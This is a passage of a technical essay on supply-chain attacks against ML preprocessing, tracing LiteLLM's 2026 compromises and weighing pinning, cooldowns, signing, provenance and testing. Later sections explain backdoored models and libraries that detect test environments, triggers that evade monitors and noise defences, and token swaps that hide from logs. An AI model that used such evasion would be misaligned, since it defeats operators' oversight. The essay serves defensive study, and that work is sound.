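LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated build system. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they believe that a hostile copy of Trivy ran during a scan and read the project's publishing credentials. They blame three weaknesses: the project had not pinned Trivy, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived passwords. The scanning job had access to more than 230 secrets, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

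The exact route is still unconfirmed. The build instructions didn't specify a version of Trivy, but the logs that Boost Security sampled from 19 to 24 March show that the build system received a clean copy. A developer or another job may have downloaded the malicious copy elsewhere. PyPI's July post instead identifies Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made build step, as the route, but Boost Security found no sign that LiteLLM used it.

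Version tags are a weak kind of pin because attackers can redirect them. The attackers pointed 75 of that build step's 76 version tags to malicious code, so even a project that requested an exact version by its tag could have received that code. A commit hash, which identifies the exact contents of a code repository, would have kept pointing to the original.

On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen access to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Its code stole credentials when a program imported a particular part of the library. In version 1.82.8, uploaded 13 minutes later, the code ran whenever Python started.

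| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Version 1.82.7 appears on PyPI |
| 10:52 | Version 1.82.8 appears |
| 11:48 | Researchers report the attack after the malware crashes their system |
| 12:49 | The attackers close the report from a maintainer's hijacked account |
| 13:38 | PyPI blocks downloads, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* |

Estimates of how long the two versions were available range from about 40 minutes, in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), to about three hours, in Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*. PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is probably the best, since PyPI blocked the packages. The 40-minute figure is hard to believe because the packages were still available when the first public report came, 69 minutes after the first upload. LiteLLM also tells anyone who installed the library before 16:00 to check for the malware.

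The hostile versions had more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimates from the library's usual download rate that 40–50% of installations were unpinned and took the latest version. The true share may be lower because security scanners and mirrors also download new releases.

LiteLLM reports that its official Docker image wasn't affected because its build pins its dependencies. It also says the image doesn't rely on the compromised PyPI packages, so pinning may not be the whole explanation. Still, anyone whose requirements file pinned LiteLLM to version 1.82.6 would have avoided both malicious releases. Dholakia and Jaff have since begun pinning the tools in their build system as well.

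### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. A lock file generated at noon on 24 March could have recorded the hash of LiteLLM 1.82.8. Later installations from a cache or a private mirror would then have passed every hash check, even after PyPI removed the file.

Pinning can even help an attacker who wants to alter features, because it keeps malicious inference code on the victim's system until someone updates the library. If the code runs only on a rare trigger, the developer may see no reason to update.

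Lock files also cover only packages, but many programs download a tokenizer, a word list or a whole model when they start. Hugging Face's transformers library, for example, can fetch a tokenizer by the model's name, and it takes the newest revision unless the developer specifies another. An attacker who could edit that model's files could give "deny" the token ID of "allow", as in NVIDIA's example, and the hash of every Python package would still match.

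The remedy is to pin these files too:

| File | How to pin it |
|---|---|
| Python library | Exact version and hash in a lock file |
| Tokenizer, chat template or model from a public hub | Full commit ID, plus a hash of each file |
| Stop-word list or normalization table | A copy in the project's own repository, plus a hash |
| Tool or step in the build system | Commit ID or file hash |

A branch name such as "main" does not pin a version, because it moves to each new revision. A program can also check the hashes of its data files at startup and exit if one has changed. This catches edits made on the server after installation, which pip misses because it checks only the downloaded packages.

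### Security updates

A pin blocks good updates as well as bad ones. This matters for preprocessing libraries because they handle input from strangers. If researchers find a flaw in the library that parses HTML for a spam filter, a spammer may be able to exploit it with a single email, and a pinned filter stays vulnerable until someone changes the pin to a patched version.

Many teams leave updating pinned versions to a bot such as GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes a change when a new release appears. A developer can review the change and run tests before accepting it. But if the bot checks daily and another program accepts its proposals automatically, the pin delays a hostile release by at most a day. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, cite earlier research that found 56% of configured Dependabot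 schedules were daily. Other programs had automatically accepted about 8% of Dependabot's proposals.

### Should developers wait before updating?

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes a bot or installer ignore releases younger than a few days. It works if someone discovers and removes a hostile release before the wait ends.

For several known attacks, D was short:

| Hostile release | Time available |
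|---|---|
| agent-framework, November 2026 | About 45 minutes |
| chalk, debug and other JavaScript packages, September 2025 | About 2 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes, according to PyPI |
| mistralai, May 2026 | About 3 hours |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days |

A one-day wait would have blocked all of these except torchtriton, which even a three-day wait would not have blocked. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports a similar count by the security engineer William Woodruff, who found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents and concludes that waiting could have blocked most of the short-lived hostile releases.

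Tanaka and colleagues found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot had set a waiting period for new releases by April 2026, most often seven days. Waiting is becoming easier, though. GitHub has since made three days the default, and the Python installers pip, uv and Poetry now offer the setting too.

Waiting before installing new releases also delays fixes. insanitybit (2025) objects in *On dependency cooldowns* that developers often can't safely wait for security patches, and doubts that waiting is effective anyway. Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait, but this only helps if someone has identified the release as a security fix. Other bug fixes still arrive late.

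In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects on moral grounds that people who wait rely on others to install the hostile release first and get hurt. The LiteLLM attack partly supports this, since the researchers who reported it had run the malware themselves. But automated scanners can detect malware without anyone being hurt. For example, PyPI automatically blocked telnyx because trusted security researchers had reported it.

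Paterson would rather have the package index hold every new release for a few days before anyone can install it. During that time, scanners could examine the release, and the index could notify the maintainers, who would recognize a release they hadn't made. The Linux distribution Debian already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" version. Holding releases at the index would also protect someone who runs `pip install` outside a project and forgets the waiting period.

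Neither kind of delay is likely to help much against altered features, which are much harder to notice than the attacks in the table. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, and He et al. cite an older study in which malicious packages took an average of 209 days to remove.

The extra days could still help if someone uses them to compare the published package with its public source code. After the March attack, LiteLLM did this for its earlier releases. The comparison would reveal a malicious rule that an attacker had added only to the published package, even if the rule never ran, but not one that a maintainer had accepted into the source.

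So it makes sense to wait a week before installing ordinary updates, and to install security fixes sooner, after a quick review. A week's delay would have blocked every attack in the table, and a text classifier rarely needs a new tokenizer feature on the day it appears.

### Accidental changes in features

Pinning also helps when there is no attacker. It keeps preprocessing the same in deployment as in training, so the features keep the meaning the model learned.

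In January 2020, version 7.0 of Pillow, a widely used Python image library, changed the default method of its resize function. The old default, nearest-neighbour, copies one original pixel for each new one, while the new default, bicubic, blends several. Shrinking a fine black-and-white checkerboard to half its width and height with the old method gives solid black or solid white, because the method picks pixels of a single colour. The new method gives an even grey, except near the edges.

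Ordinary photographs change much less than a checkerboard, and bicubic resizing usually looks better. But a classifier trained on images resized with the old method would receive different pixel values after the update, unless its developer had specified a resizing method. ML-EXray showed that a different resizing method alone can reduce accuracy.

A team can avoid this by using the same lock file for training and deployment, though two copies of the same library version can still contain different code. The example in the Python lock-file standard lists separate Windows and Linux files, each with its own hash, for version 2.2.3 of the numerical library numpy. If a developer trains on Windows and deploys on Linux, both files would pass their hash checks, but their compiled code would differ and could round some numbers differently.

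## What does a signature on a container prove?

A lock file specifies which Python packages to install, but a spam filter also needs Python itself, system libraries and data files. Operators therefore often pack everything into one container image and send it to every server. Each server needs a way to check that the image it received is the one the developers built.

### From the build to the running container

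Suppose the developers of the toy spam filter publish their image in a registry, a server that stores images for download. A signed image goes through four steps:

1. The build system packs the files into layers and computes a hash of each. It lists these hashes in a small file called the manifest. The hash of the manifest is the image's digest.
2. Cosign, a tool from the open-source project Sigstore, signs the digest and stores the signature in the registry.
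3. Cosign also records the signature in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can quietly rewrite it.
4. When somebody asks a cluster of servers to start the image, a program called an admission controller checks the signature. If it doesn't match the digest and an identity the operator trusts, the cluster refuses to start the image.

Write H for the hash function, L₁ to Lₙ for the layers and c for the image's settings, such as its start-up command. Leaving out some details of the manifest, the digest is

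D = H(H(L₁), …, H(Lₙ), H(c)).

If someone adds "not" to a stop-word list inside the image, the hash of that layer changes, and so does D. One signature on D therefore covers every file in the image.

Most people refer to images by tags, such as `latest` or `v1.4`. A tag is a name that the registry connects to a digest, and unless the registry forbids it, anyone with publishing rights can connect the tag to a different digest. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* advises against using `latest` on live systems and recommends pinning the digest. An operator who verifies a tag and then starts it could get a different image if the tag is reassigned in between. It is safer to look up the digest once, verify it and start the image by that digest.

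### Stored keys and keyless signing

In the older method, the build system keeps a private key for years and users verify signatures with the matching public key. Anyone who copies the private key can use any computer to sign any image, and users will accept those signatures until they stop trusting the key.

Users also need a genuine copy of the public key. LiteLLM tells them to download it from a particular commit, because the contents of a commit cannot change. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the repository could replace both the key and the image.

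Keyless signing uses a key for only a few minutes. The release workflow, an automated script on GitHub, obtains a token from GitHub that identifies the workflow. Sigstore accepts this token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to the workflow. Cosign signs the digest with that key, then discards the key. The log shows that Cosign signed the digest while the certificate was valid.

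The user then checks the name of the workflow instead of a public key. For new LiteLLM images, the workflow is release.yml on the main branch of the BerriAI/project-releaser repository. LiteLLM warns users to require this exact name, because a loose pattern could accept a signature from another workflow or branch.

### When nobody checks the signature

A signature has no effect unless something checks it. Kubernetes, the most common system for running clusters, doesn't check cosign signatures unless the operator installs an admission controller. Without one, Kubernetes will start an unsigned copy of the spam filter.

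Even with a controller, protection depends on the settings. Sigstore's controller checks only the parts of a cluster that the operator has labelled for checking. An operator can also list several trusted keys and workflows, and an image passes if it matches any of them. An image signed with a compromised key therefore still passes until the operator removes that key from the list, even if they have added a better one.

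According to LiteLLM, Amazon's cloud services don't natively verify cosign signatures when they start an image. Google's Binary Authorization can, but it needs a public key, so it cannot check keyless signatures. Where the service can't do the check, operators have to run it in their own deployment scripts.

### A valid signature on a faulty image

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or workflow approved the image's digest, and that the image has not changed since. The recipient still has to trust the signer's whole supply chain, and the ImpNet paper makes this point about models.

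A signature doesn't prove that a container's contents are harmless, or even that they work. LiteLLM has signed the images in its main registry since version 1.83.0, and it signed the faulty versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 in the same way as good ones. In July 2026, those two versions accidentally moved some instructions to a different place in the text they sent to Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service. The answers were still correct, but the service stopped recognizing text it had already processed, and LiteLLM reports that the affected customers' daily spending doubled or tripled.

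Likewise, if an attacker replaces the preprocessing φ with a hostile version φ̃ before the build, D is the digest of the hostile image, and the pipeline signs it as usual.

### How LiteLLM's pipeline signed malware

On 21 October 2026, in LiteLLM's own words, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May. The table combines that account with the exact publication times from *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a summary for Korean PyTorch users.

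| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff remove the file but never revoke the key |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter the tool and takes a GitHub token that belongs to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization |
| After 10 October | The attacker runs workflows in internal repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers |
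| 21 October, 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI, and the container images follow seven minutes later |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI stops offering it |
| 13:51 | GitHub's container registry stops offering the images |
| 14:20 | Docker Hub stops offering them |

The attacker wanted the pipeline to build LiteLLM from a different repository. They first proposed the change through the normal process but could not get the required approval. They then used the owner's token to turn off the repository's protections and made the change directly. GitHub did not require a second login step because it treats such tokens as having already passed that step.

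*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the new source was `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` by one hyphen. A signature check that accepted any name starting with "Berri" would not have distinguished the two.

The attacker still had to get the release approved. Normally an engineer had to start each release, and a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes faster, so that any second engineer could approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

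Jensen and Wang's account, written after the investigation, replaces the theory in early reports, including Cornelißen's, that the tokens came from the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server.

Four tags pointed to the malicious image: `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. A server that downloaded `latest` during those two and a half hours received the malware, and it would have passed a signature check. Servers that downloaded an earlier version by its digest were safe.

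Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of infected machines is unknown. By 26 October, no organization had publicly confirmed a break-in through the release.

### Why the hardening after March did not help

Park notes that after the March attack, LiteLLM moved its releases to a separate repository, started signing its images and made its Docker Hub tags unchangeable. It also adopted Trusted Publishing, which lets PyPI accept uploads from a named workflow, so the project does not need to keep a long-lived upload password.

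These measures are suited to attacks like the one in March, in which outsiders stole publishing credentials and bypassed the normal release process. With Trusted Publishing, there would have been no such credentials to steal. But in October the attacker used the normal release process, so the same measures made the malicious version look genuine. Unchangeable tags didn't help either, because `v1.107.0` was a new tag and `latest` is supposed to move.

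LiteLLM's first report said that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The controls look much less independent in the later account, because the owner's token could switch off the repository's protections. Jensen and Wang concede that it could also have removed the approval rule. They believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens mainly to avoid suspicious entries in the audit logs.

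So the office device probably wouldn't have stopped this attacker, though bypassing it might have attracted attention sooner. A second signature would have been a stronger barrier if its key had been on a device outside GitHub and users' clusters had refused any image without that signature, because no GitHub token could have turned off that requirement.

### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organization except one account it knew was safe. It then assumed that the attacker had copied every secret it owned, and began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers.

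On 23 October LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key. It tells users to trust the old key only for images published before version 1.107.0. This exception is awkward to enforce because a plain check with the old key does not compare release dates. If an operator still has a copy of the malicious image and still trusts the old key, the image would pass the check.

Since 15 November, LiteLLM has used keyless signing for all new releases. This removes the stored key, so an attacker can no longer copy it and sign images elsewhere. It also makes recovery simpler, because an attacker who loses access to the workflow can't sign any more images.

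Keyless signing alone would probably not have stopped the October attack. The trusted identity is now the release workflow on the main branch of the release repository, and the attacker changed that repository. If the change was on the main branch, the malicious image would have carried the correct identity.

The public log can also help a project notice an attack, because the project can monitor it and alert its engineers to every new signature in its name. With such alerts, the engineer whose token approved version 1.107.0 could have reported that they had not approved it. This would not have prevented the release, but it might have shortened the roughly 80 minutes before LiteLLM found out.

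LiteLLM made two further changes in November that do not directly affect the release process. It opened a private registry that gives users fixes for the most severe security flaws before the public learns of them, and it began preparing fixes based on a code review by Trail of Bits.

### Would provenance or a rebuild have exposed the release?

A signature identifies who approved a container image, and provenance also records how the image was built. Provenance usually uses a format from in-toto, a framework for signed statements about software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for secure builds, defines what provenance should include, such as the build platform, build instructions, inputs and source code. At SLSA's higher levels, the build platform signs the provenance, which makes it hard for a hostile build script to forge.

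A reproducible build allows a further check, because anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same bytes. An outsider can therefore rebuild a release and compare the result with the published copy.

Applied to LiteLLM 1.107.0, the checks would have given these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Signature with the stored key | Pass |
| Keyless signature from the release workflow | Pass, if the attacker's change was on the main branch |
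| Provenance that names only the release workflow | Pass, on the same condition |
| Provenance that names the source repository, with a rule that it must be `BerriAI/litellm` | Fail |
| Rebuild from the official source | Fail |

The difference between the third and fourth rows is easy to overlook. GitHub's automatically generated provenance names the repository that contains the workflow. For LiteLLM, this would be the release repository whether the release was honest or malicious. The workflow fetches the code from a second repository, so the record must also list that repository. A program must then compare its name with the expected one, because a person could easily miss the extra hyphen.

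In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) compared every file in the release's source archive with LiteLLM's public code, which is simpler than a full rebuild. The archive contained one malicious line, which configured the build tool to include an extra folder. The folder itself was only in the wheels, so this kind of comparison should cover them too.

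Singh also found harmless differences between the release and its public source. The release's official tag pointed to code labelled 1.108.0, while most of the release matched a later commit. Four other files had a small edit that was also present in legitimate releases. A strict comparison would have raised an alarm for legitimate releases too, and users would soon have learned to ignore it. For the comparison to be useful, LiteLLM would first need to make its legitimate releases match their public source exactly. This is harder for compiled parts, because a different compiler version can change the bytes.

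Like LiteLLM's comparison after the March attack, a rebuild would reveal a rule that alters features if it exists only in the published package, but not if a maintainer has accepted it into the source. It would also miss a backdoor like ImpNet's if both builds used the same compromised compiler.

### Files outside the signed image

Suppose the toy spam filter runs from an uncompromised image whose signature the cluster has checked. It can still use preprocessing that nobody signed, because a running container also reads files from outside its image.

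Like a lock file, the digest does not cover a tokenizer that the program downloads from a public hub at start-up. To save time, operators often keep such downloads in a cache that several containers share, so anyone who can write to the cache can change the tokenizer for all of them.

A mounted volume, a folder that the operator attaches to a container, can hide signed files. If the operator attaches a volume over the image folder that holds a stop-word list, the program reads the volume's list instead. Similarly, the environment variable PYTHONPATH can make Python load a library from an attached folder instead of the copy in the image. The image's signature doesn't cover variables that the operator sets at deployment.

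In January 2026, somebody mistakenly added a badly formatted entry to a shared list of model prices in LiteLLM's public repository. According to LiteLLM, installed copies of the program silently fell back on an older list stored with the package, and users of older versions lost cost tracking for newer models. The team reversed the change in about 20 minutes, and no requests failed. The incident still shows that an edit to one file outside the package can change the behaviour of installed software.

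Hostile code can also exploit this gap. The second part of the October malware looked up a server address every hour, then downloaded and ran code from that server. Singh could examine the files in the package, but their digest did not determine what the downloaded code would do. An attacker could have used the same channel to change a tokenizer in memory weeks after the operator had verified the image.

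The most direct remedy is to put the tokenizer, word lists and normalization tables into the image during the build and block downloads at start-up. If a file is too large or changes too often, the operator can mount its folder as read-only and have the program check the file's hash before loading it. A read-only file system inside the container prevents later edits to the signed files, but not changes in memory.

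### Signing the whole model package

Developers often store large models outside the container image because including them would make it enormous, and they usually store the tokenizers with the models. A separate signature can cover the whole model folder.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of a library for this purpose. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer helped develop it. The library computes the hash of each file in the folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It supports stored keys and Sigstore's keyless method.

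For a folder with three files, the manifest might look like this:

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 91c4… |
| tokenizer.json | 3be0… |
| chat_template.jinja | d27a… |

If someone edits the tokenizer, its hash no longer matches and verification fails, even though the weights are intact. Verifying the package signature also detects genuine weights paired with another model's genuine tokenizer.

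A signature on a model folder has the same limits as one on a container. The attacker in Huang and colleagues' study publishes an altered model under their own account and could just as easily sign the whole folder. That signature would be valid, so the user has to know whose signature to expect. The code that cleans the text before it reaches the tokenizer usually isn't in the model folder, so the operator also needs a signed container.

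Model signing was still not widely adopted in 2025. NVIDIA began signing the models it publishes in its own catalogue that year, but Hugging Face's hub did not require signatures. An operator who downloads an unsigned model can still review the folder, sign it with their own key and set the filter not to start if the signature check fails. This prevents anyone from changing the tokenizer unnoticed between the review and the next start, though it does not prove that the original tokenizer was uncompromised.

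## Can tests and runtime checks find altered features?

A signature or matching hash shows that a file is the one somebody approved, but the file may already have been malicious when it was approved. The project's own pipeline signed LiteLLM 1.107.0, for example, even though it was malicious. The developer has to detect such a file from its behavior, which tests can do before deployment and runtime checks can do while the filter handles live mail.

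### A test suite with stored features

A small test suite for the three-word spam filter could store the correct features and label for each of these messages:

| Raw message | free, winner, meeting | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free gift for every winner | 1, 1, 0 | 2.5 | spam |
| Free gift for every ｗｉｎｎｅｒ | 1, 1, 0 | 2.5 | spam |
| `<b>FREE</b>` gift inside | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | spam |
| Meeting moved to noon | 0, 0, 1 | −2.8 | not spam |

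The second message has "winner" in full-width letters, which normalization should turn into ordinary ones. For each message, a test program sends the raw bytes through the whole pipeline and reads the features the model receives. It then compares the features and the final label with the stored values.

If a compromised library stops converting full-width letters, the second message has the features 1, 0, 0 and a score of 0.5, which is still above zero. All four labels are therefore correct, and a test that checks only labels passes, but the feature comparison detects the change. The fault is serious because a spammer who writes both "free" and "winner" in full-width letters would score −1.0 and reach the inbox.

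The test suite also needs to check labels, because an altered vocabulary can make a chat model's answer "spam" come out as "safe" even when the features are correct.

Hugging Face's test code for transformers compares a tokenizer's output with stored lists of token IDs. A developer can also check the tokenizer's whole vocabulary, since it is a finite list. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) shows how to print every entry with its ID and inspect the normalizer and the other stages. Comparing the loaded vocabulary with a trusted copy would catch both NVIDIA's "deny" example and the swaps in Huang and colleagues' attack, even if the affected words are rare.

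The stored features should come from the preprocessing that the developer used in training. Developers often regenerate a test's expected results after an update to save time. If they do that with a compromised library, the altered features will become the expected results, and later tests won't detect them.

The tests should also run inside the exact container image that will go live, started by its digest, with the same environment variables and attached folders. Tests run elsewhere could miss an attack like one NVIDIA describes, in which a script in the start-up folder of Jupyter, a program for interactive coding, edits the tokenizer file just before the pipeline loads it.

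### How many tests a rare trigger takes

Four messages will not reveal a rule that applies to one message in a thousand. Let p be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. If the inputs are independent, the chance that none of n tests contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of including at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ must be 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is about −3, and the bottom is close to −p when p is small. The developer therefore needs about 3/p tests:

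| Share of inputs with the trigger | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 2⁻²², or 1 in 4.2 million | 12.6 million |

Medical researchers have the same problem with rare side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the formula for a trial in which no patient has the side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of patients, the "rule of 3". By this rule, if the filter gives correct results on 3,000 randomly chosen messages, we can be 95% confident that the library alters fewer than one in 1,000 messages in the mail they were drawn from. The rule also applies to subgroups, so if only 30 of the 3,000 messages are in Finnish, the library could still be altering one Finnish message in ten.

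Passing a short test run rules out only frequent failures. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked AI coding agents to write programs for the same missile-defence calculation and kept the 48 that passed all of 200 random tests. On a million further inputs, those programs failed an average of 387 times, a rate of about 0.04%. By the rule of 3, 200 passes exclude only failure rates above 1.5%, so the tests were too few to rule out failures this rare.

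Tests that compare only labels need even more inputs. If a fraction p of inputs contain the trigger, and the trigger changes the label with probability q, the developer needs about 3/(pq) tests. For example, if one message in 1,000 contains the trigger and a fifth of those get a different label, the developer needs about 15,000 tests instead of 3,000.

Feature tests also take less work to prepare. A person has to label each message for a label test, but a trusted copy of the preprocessing can compute the expected features automatically. At 1,000 messages a second, even 12.6 million would take three and a half hours. Finding inputs that contain the trigger is the difficult part.

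### A trigger can be hard to guess and still be common

The figure of 2⁻²² comes from ImpNet, the compiler backdoor. Clifford and colleagues measure a trigger's entropy as the number of yes-or-no guesses that a defender who knows the trigger's general style would have to get right to identify it.

In their text example, the trigger is a pattern of spacings between seven occurrences of "and", each at most nine tokens after the previous one. They count 9⁷ patterns, about 4.8 million, which is just over 22 bits. Seven words have only six gaps, so a stricter count might give 19 bits. The image trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with three colour channels, so it has 300 values. Each value either matches a reference value or doesn't, which gives 300 bits.

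Entropy measures how hard the trigger is to guess, not how often it occurs in real text. A trigger word chosen at random from a vocabulary of 32,768 words has 15 bits of entropy whether it is "good" or "xylophone", but a test set of film reviews will contain "good" many times and may never contain "xylophone".

So the 12.6 million tests in the table would be texts that a tester had written to fit the style, with seven "and"s at random spacings, rather than ordinary emails. A tester who knew the style that well would do better to try all 4.8 million patterns once, which takes 80 minutes at 1,000 a second and is certain to succeed. Ordinary text seldom has seven "and"s so close together, and Clifford and colleagues found no match for their pattern in all of Wikipedia.

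The same pattern could be common in live mail, because a spammer can put it in every message. Finding a 300-bit pattern by random testing is infeasible because it would take about 6 × 10⁹⁰ images.

ImpNet changes the answer after the features have been computed, so only a label test could reveal it. A compromised preprocessing library could use the same kind of trigger to change the features themselves.

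### Tests without stored answers

Metamorphic testing needs no stored answers. The tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, then checks that the output stays the same. For the spam filter, the change could be an added HTML tag or a doubled space. Compiler developers apply the method to programs, which are a compiler's input. *TorchProbe* (2023), for example, rewrites machine-learning programs in ways that should not change their results for any valid input. The method has a good record of finding accidental faults. *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) credits it with finding more than 1,000 bugs in compilers such as GCC.

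Clifford and colleagues argue that comparing a model's outputs before and after a harmless change to the input would miss ImpNet, because the outputs would match whether or not the backdoor was there. Neither the original test input nor the changed one contains the trigger, so both get the normal answer. Even if a test input did contain the trigger, a change such as an extra HTML tag would probably leave it in place, and both versions would get the attacker's answer. The outputs differ only if the change happens to create or destroy the trigger.

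### A backdoor that no query can find

More tests do not help against the backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, which responds only to a valid digital signature hidden in the input. Their theorem assumes that nobody can feasibly forge a signature. Such signatures are possible if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on their existence. The theorem also assumes that the tester has realistic computing time and can only submit inputs and read the answers, and that the input has room for a signature.

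Testing fails to detect the alteration because the altered system differs from the original only on inputs with a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature, which contradicts the first assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues state the theorem for models, but the argument does not depend on what the function returns, so it also applies to a wrapper around φ that returns false features only for signed inputs. Comparing every feature therefore gives a tester no advantage over seeing only the labels. An email can easily hold a signature, but the toy filter's three counts are too small to hold one, so the hostile code has to read the message before the counting step.

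Even a reviewer who finds the signature check in the code cannot produce an input that triggers it, so they would have to argue from the code that the check is hostile. The theorem covers only the system's answers, not how long the system takes to produce them. A signature check takes time, so a careful timing comparison might reveal it.

The theorem shows that a clean test report, however long, cannot prove that a library has no backdoor.

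### Code that recognizes a test

Hostile code can also stay inactive during testing. The altered GPT-2-XL from Trail of Bits checked the computer's time zone, and other code could just as easily check the date or look for the name of a testing tool.

The attack by Arif and colleagues, which alters a model's output through a wrapper script and a configuration file, has two conditions of this kind. The script needs a secret key that the operator's system supplies only at run time, for example in an environment variable. In a test environment without the key, the output is normal for every input. The script also computes a hash of its own text, ignoring comments and spacing, and behaves normally if the hash has changed. An investigator who added a line of code to record what the script was doing would therefore switch the attack off.

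Hostile code may behave normally when it recognizes a test environment, which is a good reason to test the unmodified image with its real settings. Developers can also mix test messages with ordinary mail on the live servers, so that the code cannot detect the test from its environment. They should also vary the senders and the clock. None of this helps if the trigger is in the input and the tester cannot guess it.

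### Checking live inputs

Someone has to send a trigger to benefit from it, so a check that runs on live mail will eventually encounter the trigger, even if no tester could have found it.

The easiest check is to verify the hash of each data file as the program loads it. NVIDIA recommends verifying tokenizers at runtime as well as in storage, because an attacker can leave the original file unchanged and make the program read from a different cache folder. A program should hash the bytes it has read and then use those same bytes, or an attacker could replace the file after the check but before loading. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has checked the hashes of the files it downloads since version 0.6.0, according to the changelog in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken*.

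The check must cover every file that affects the result. When Arif and colleagues left only the wrapper and configuration files unsigned, their attack still worked 75% to 82% of the time on the five main models. Signing the whole bundle blocked the attack. Their defence compares the script's hash with a trusted one and refuses to run the script if they differ, which works only if the operator has a clean copy to start from. File checks cannot detect code that changes a tokenizer in memory after loading, as in the tqdm example.

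### Logging what the model received

Most systems log a message as text. If a tokenizer has given "deny" the ID of "allow", the log shows "deny" and looks normal. NVIDIA warns that investigators may not be able to tell what happened from the text alone, and recommends logging the tokens.

This has become easier for language models. From version 0.10.2, the model server vLLM can return the token IDs of both the prompt and the answer, according to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*. The prompt IDs include whatever the chat template added, so they would reveal hidden instructions like those in Wang and colleagues' attack. An investigator should decode them with a clean copy of the tokenizer, because the altered one might turn them back into harmless-looking text.

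The original token IDs need to be saved, because the same string can have several token sequences and recomputing the IDs from saved text may give a different one. In vLLM's example, a model writes "HAVING" as H and AVING, but the tokenizer splits the finished word into HAV and ING. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* also notes that decoding a sequence and encoding it again can produce different tokens.

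A log is mainly useful after a compromise is discovered, when the operator wants to know which past decisions were wrong. It does not block altered features by itself. A compromised program can also write a false log, so the input should be recorded at the point where the model reads it.

### Watching for unusual features

An operator can also monitor feature statistics across many inputs, such as the average number of tokens per character or the share of messages that contain "meeting". This makes changes that affect every input easy to detect. The altered merge rules in Verma and Zhang's study doubled the number of tokens per character, which would show up on a chart within minutes.

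Rare triggers are harder to detect from feature counts. Suppose the filter handles 100,000 messages a day and 5% of them contain "meeting". Chance alone will make the daily count vary by about 70 either side of 5,000. If one message in 10,000 has the trigger and is falsely recorded as containing "meeting", the count rises by at most ten. A large spam campaign would be much easier to detect. If a fifth of all mail had the trigger, the share recorded as containing "meeting" would rise to 24%.

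A more careful attacker could avoid even that jump by copying the features of many different harmless messages. Each copied list is the true feature list of a real message, so a monitor that checks only features would treat the altered message the same way as the real one. The monitor might detect that the mail as a whole looked less like spam than usual, or that some feature lists occurred twice, but it could not identify which individual messages were altered. Clifford and colleagues similarly conclude that filters for unusual inputs fail against ImpNet because its trigger is not an outlier.

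They also suggest running the model twice on each input, once with a little random noise added. If the noise destroys the trigger, the two answers will differ. This at least doubles the computing time or hardware needed, and an attacker can design a trigger that survives the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a related method that averages the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input. This removes the trigger's effect if the noise is much larger than the trigger, but more noise also makes the classifier less accurate. Both methods suit images better than text, which has no obvious equivalent of slightly changing every pixel.

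### Computing the features twice

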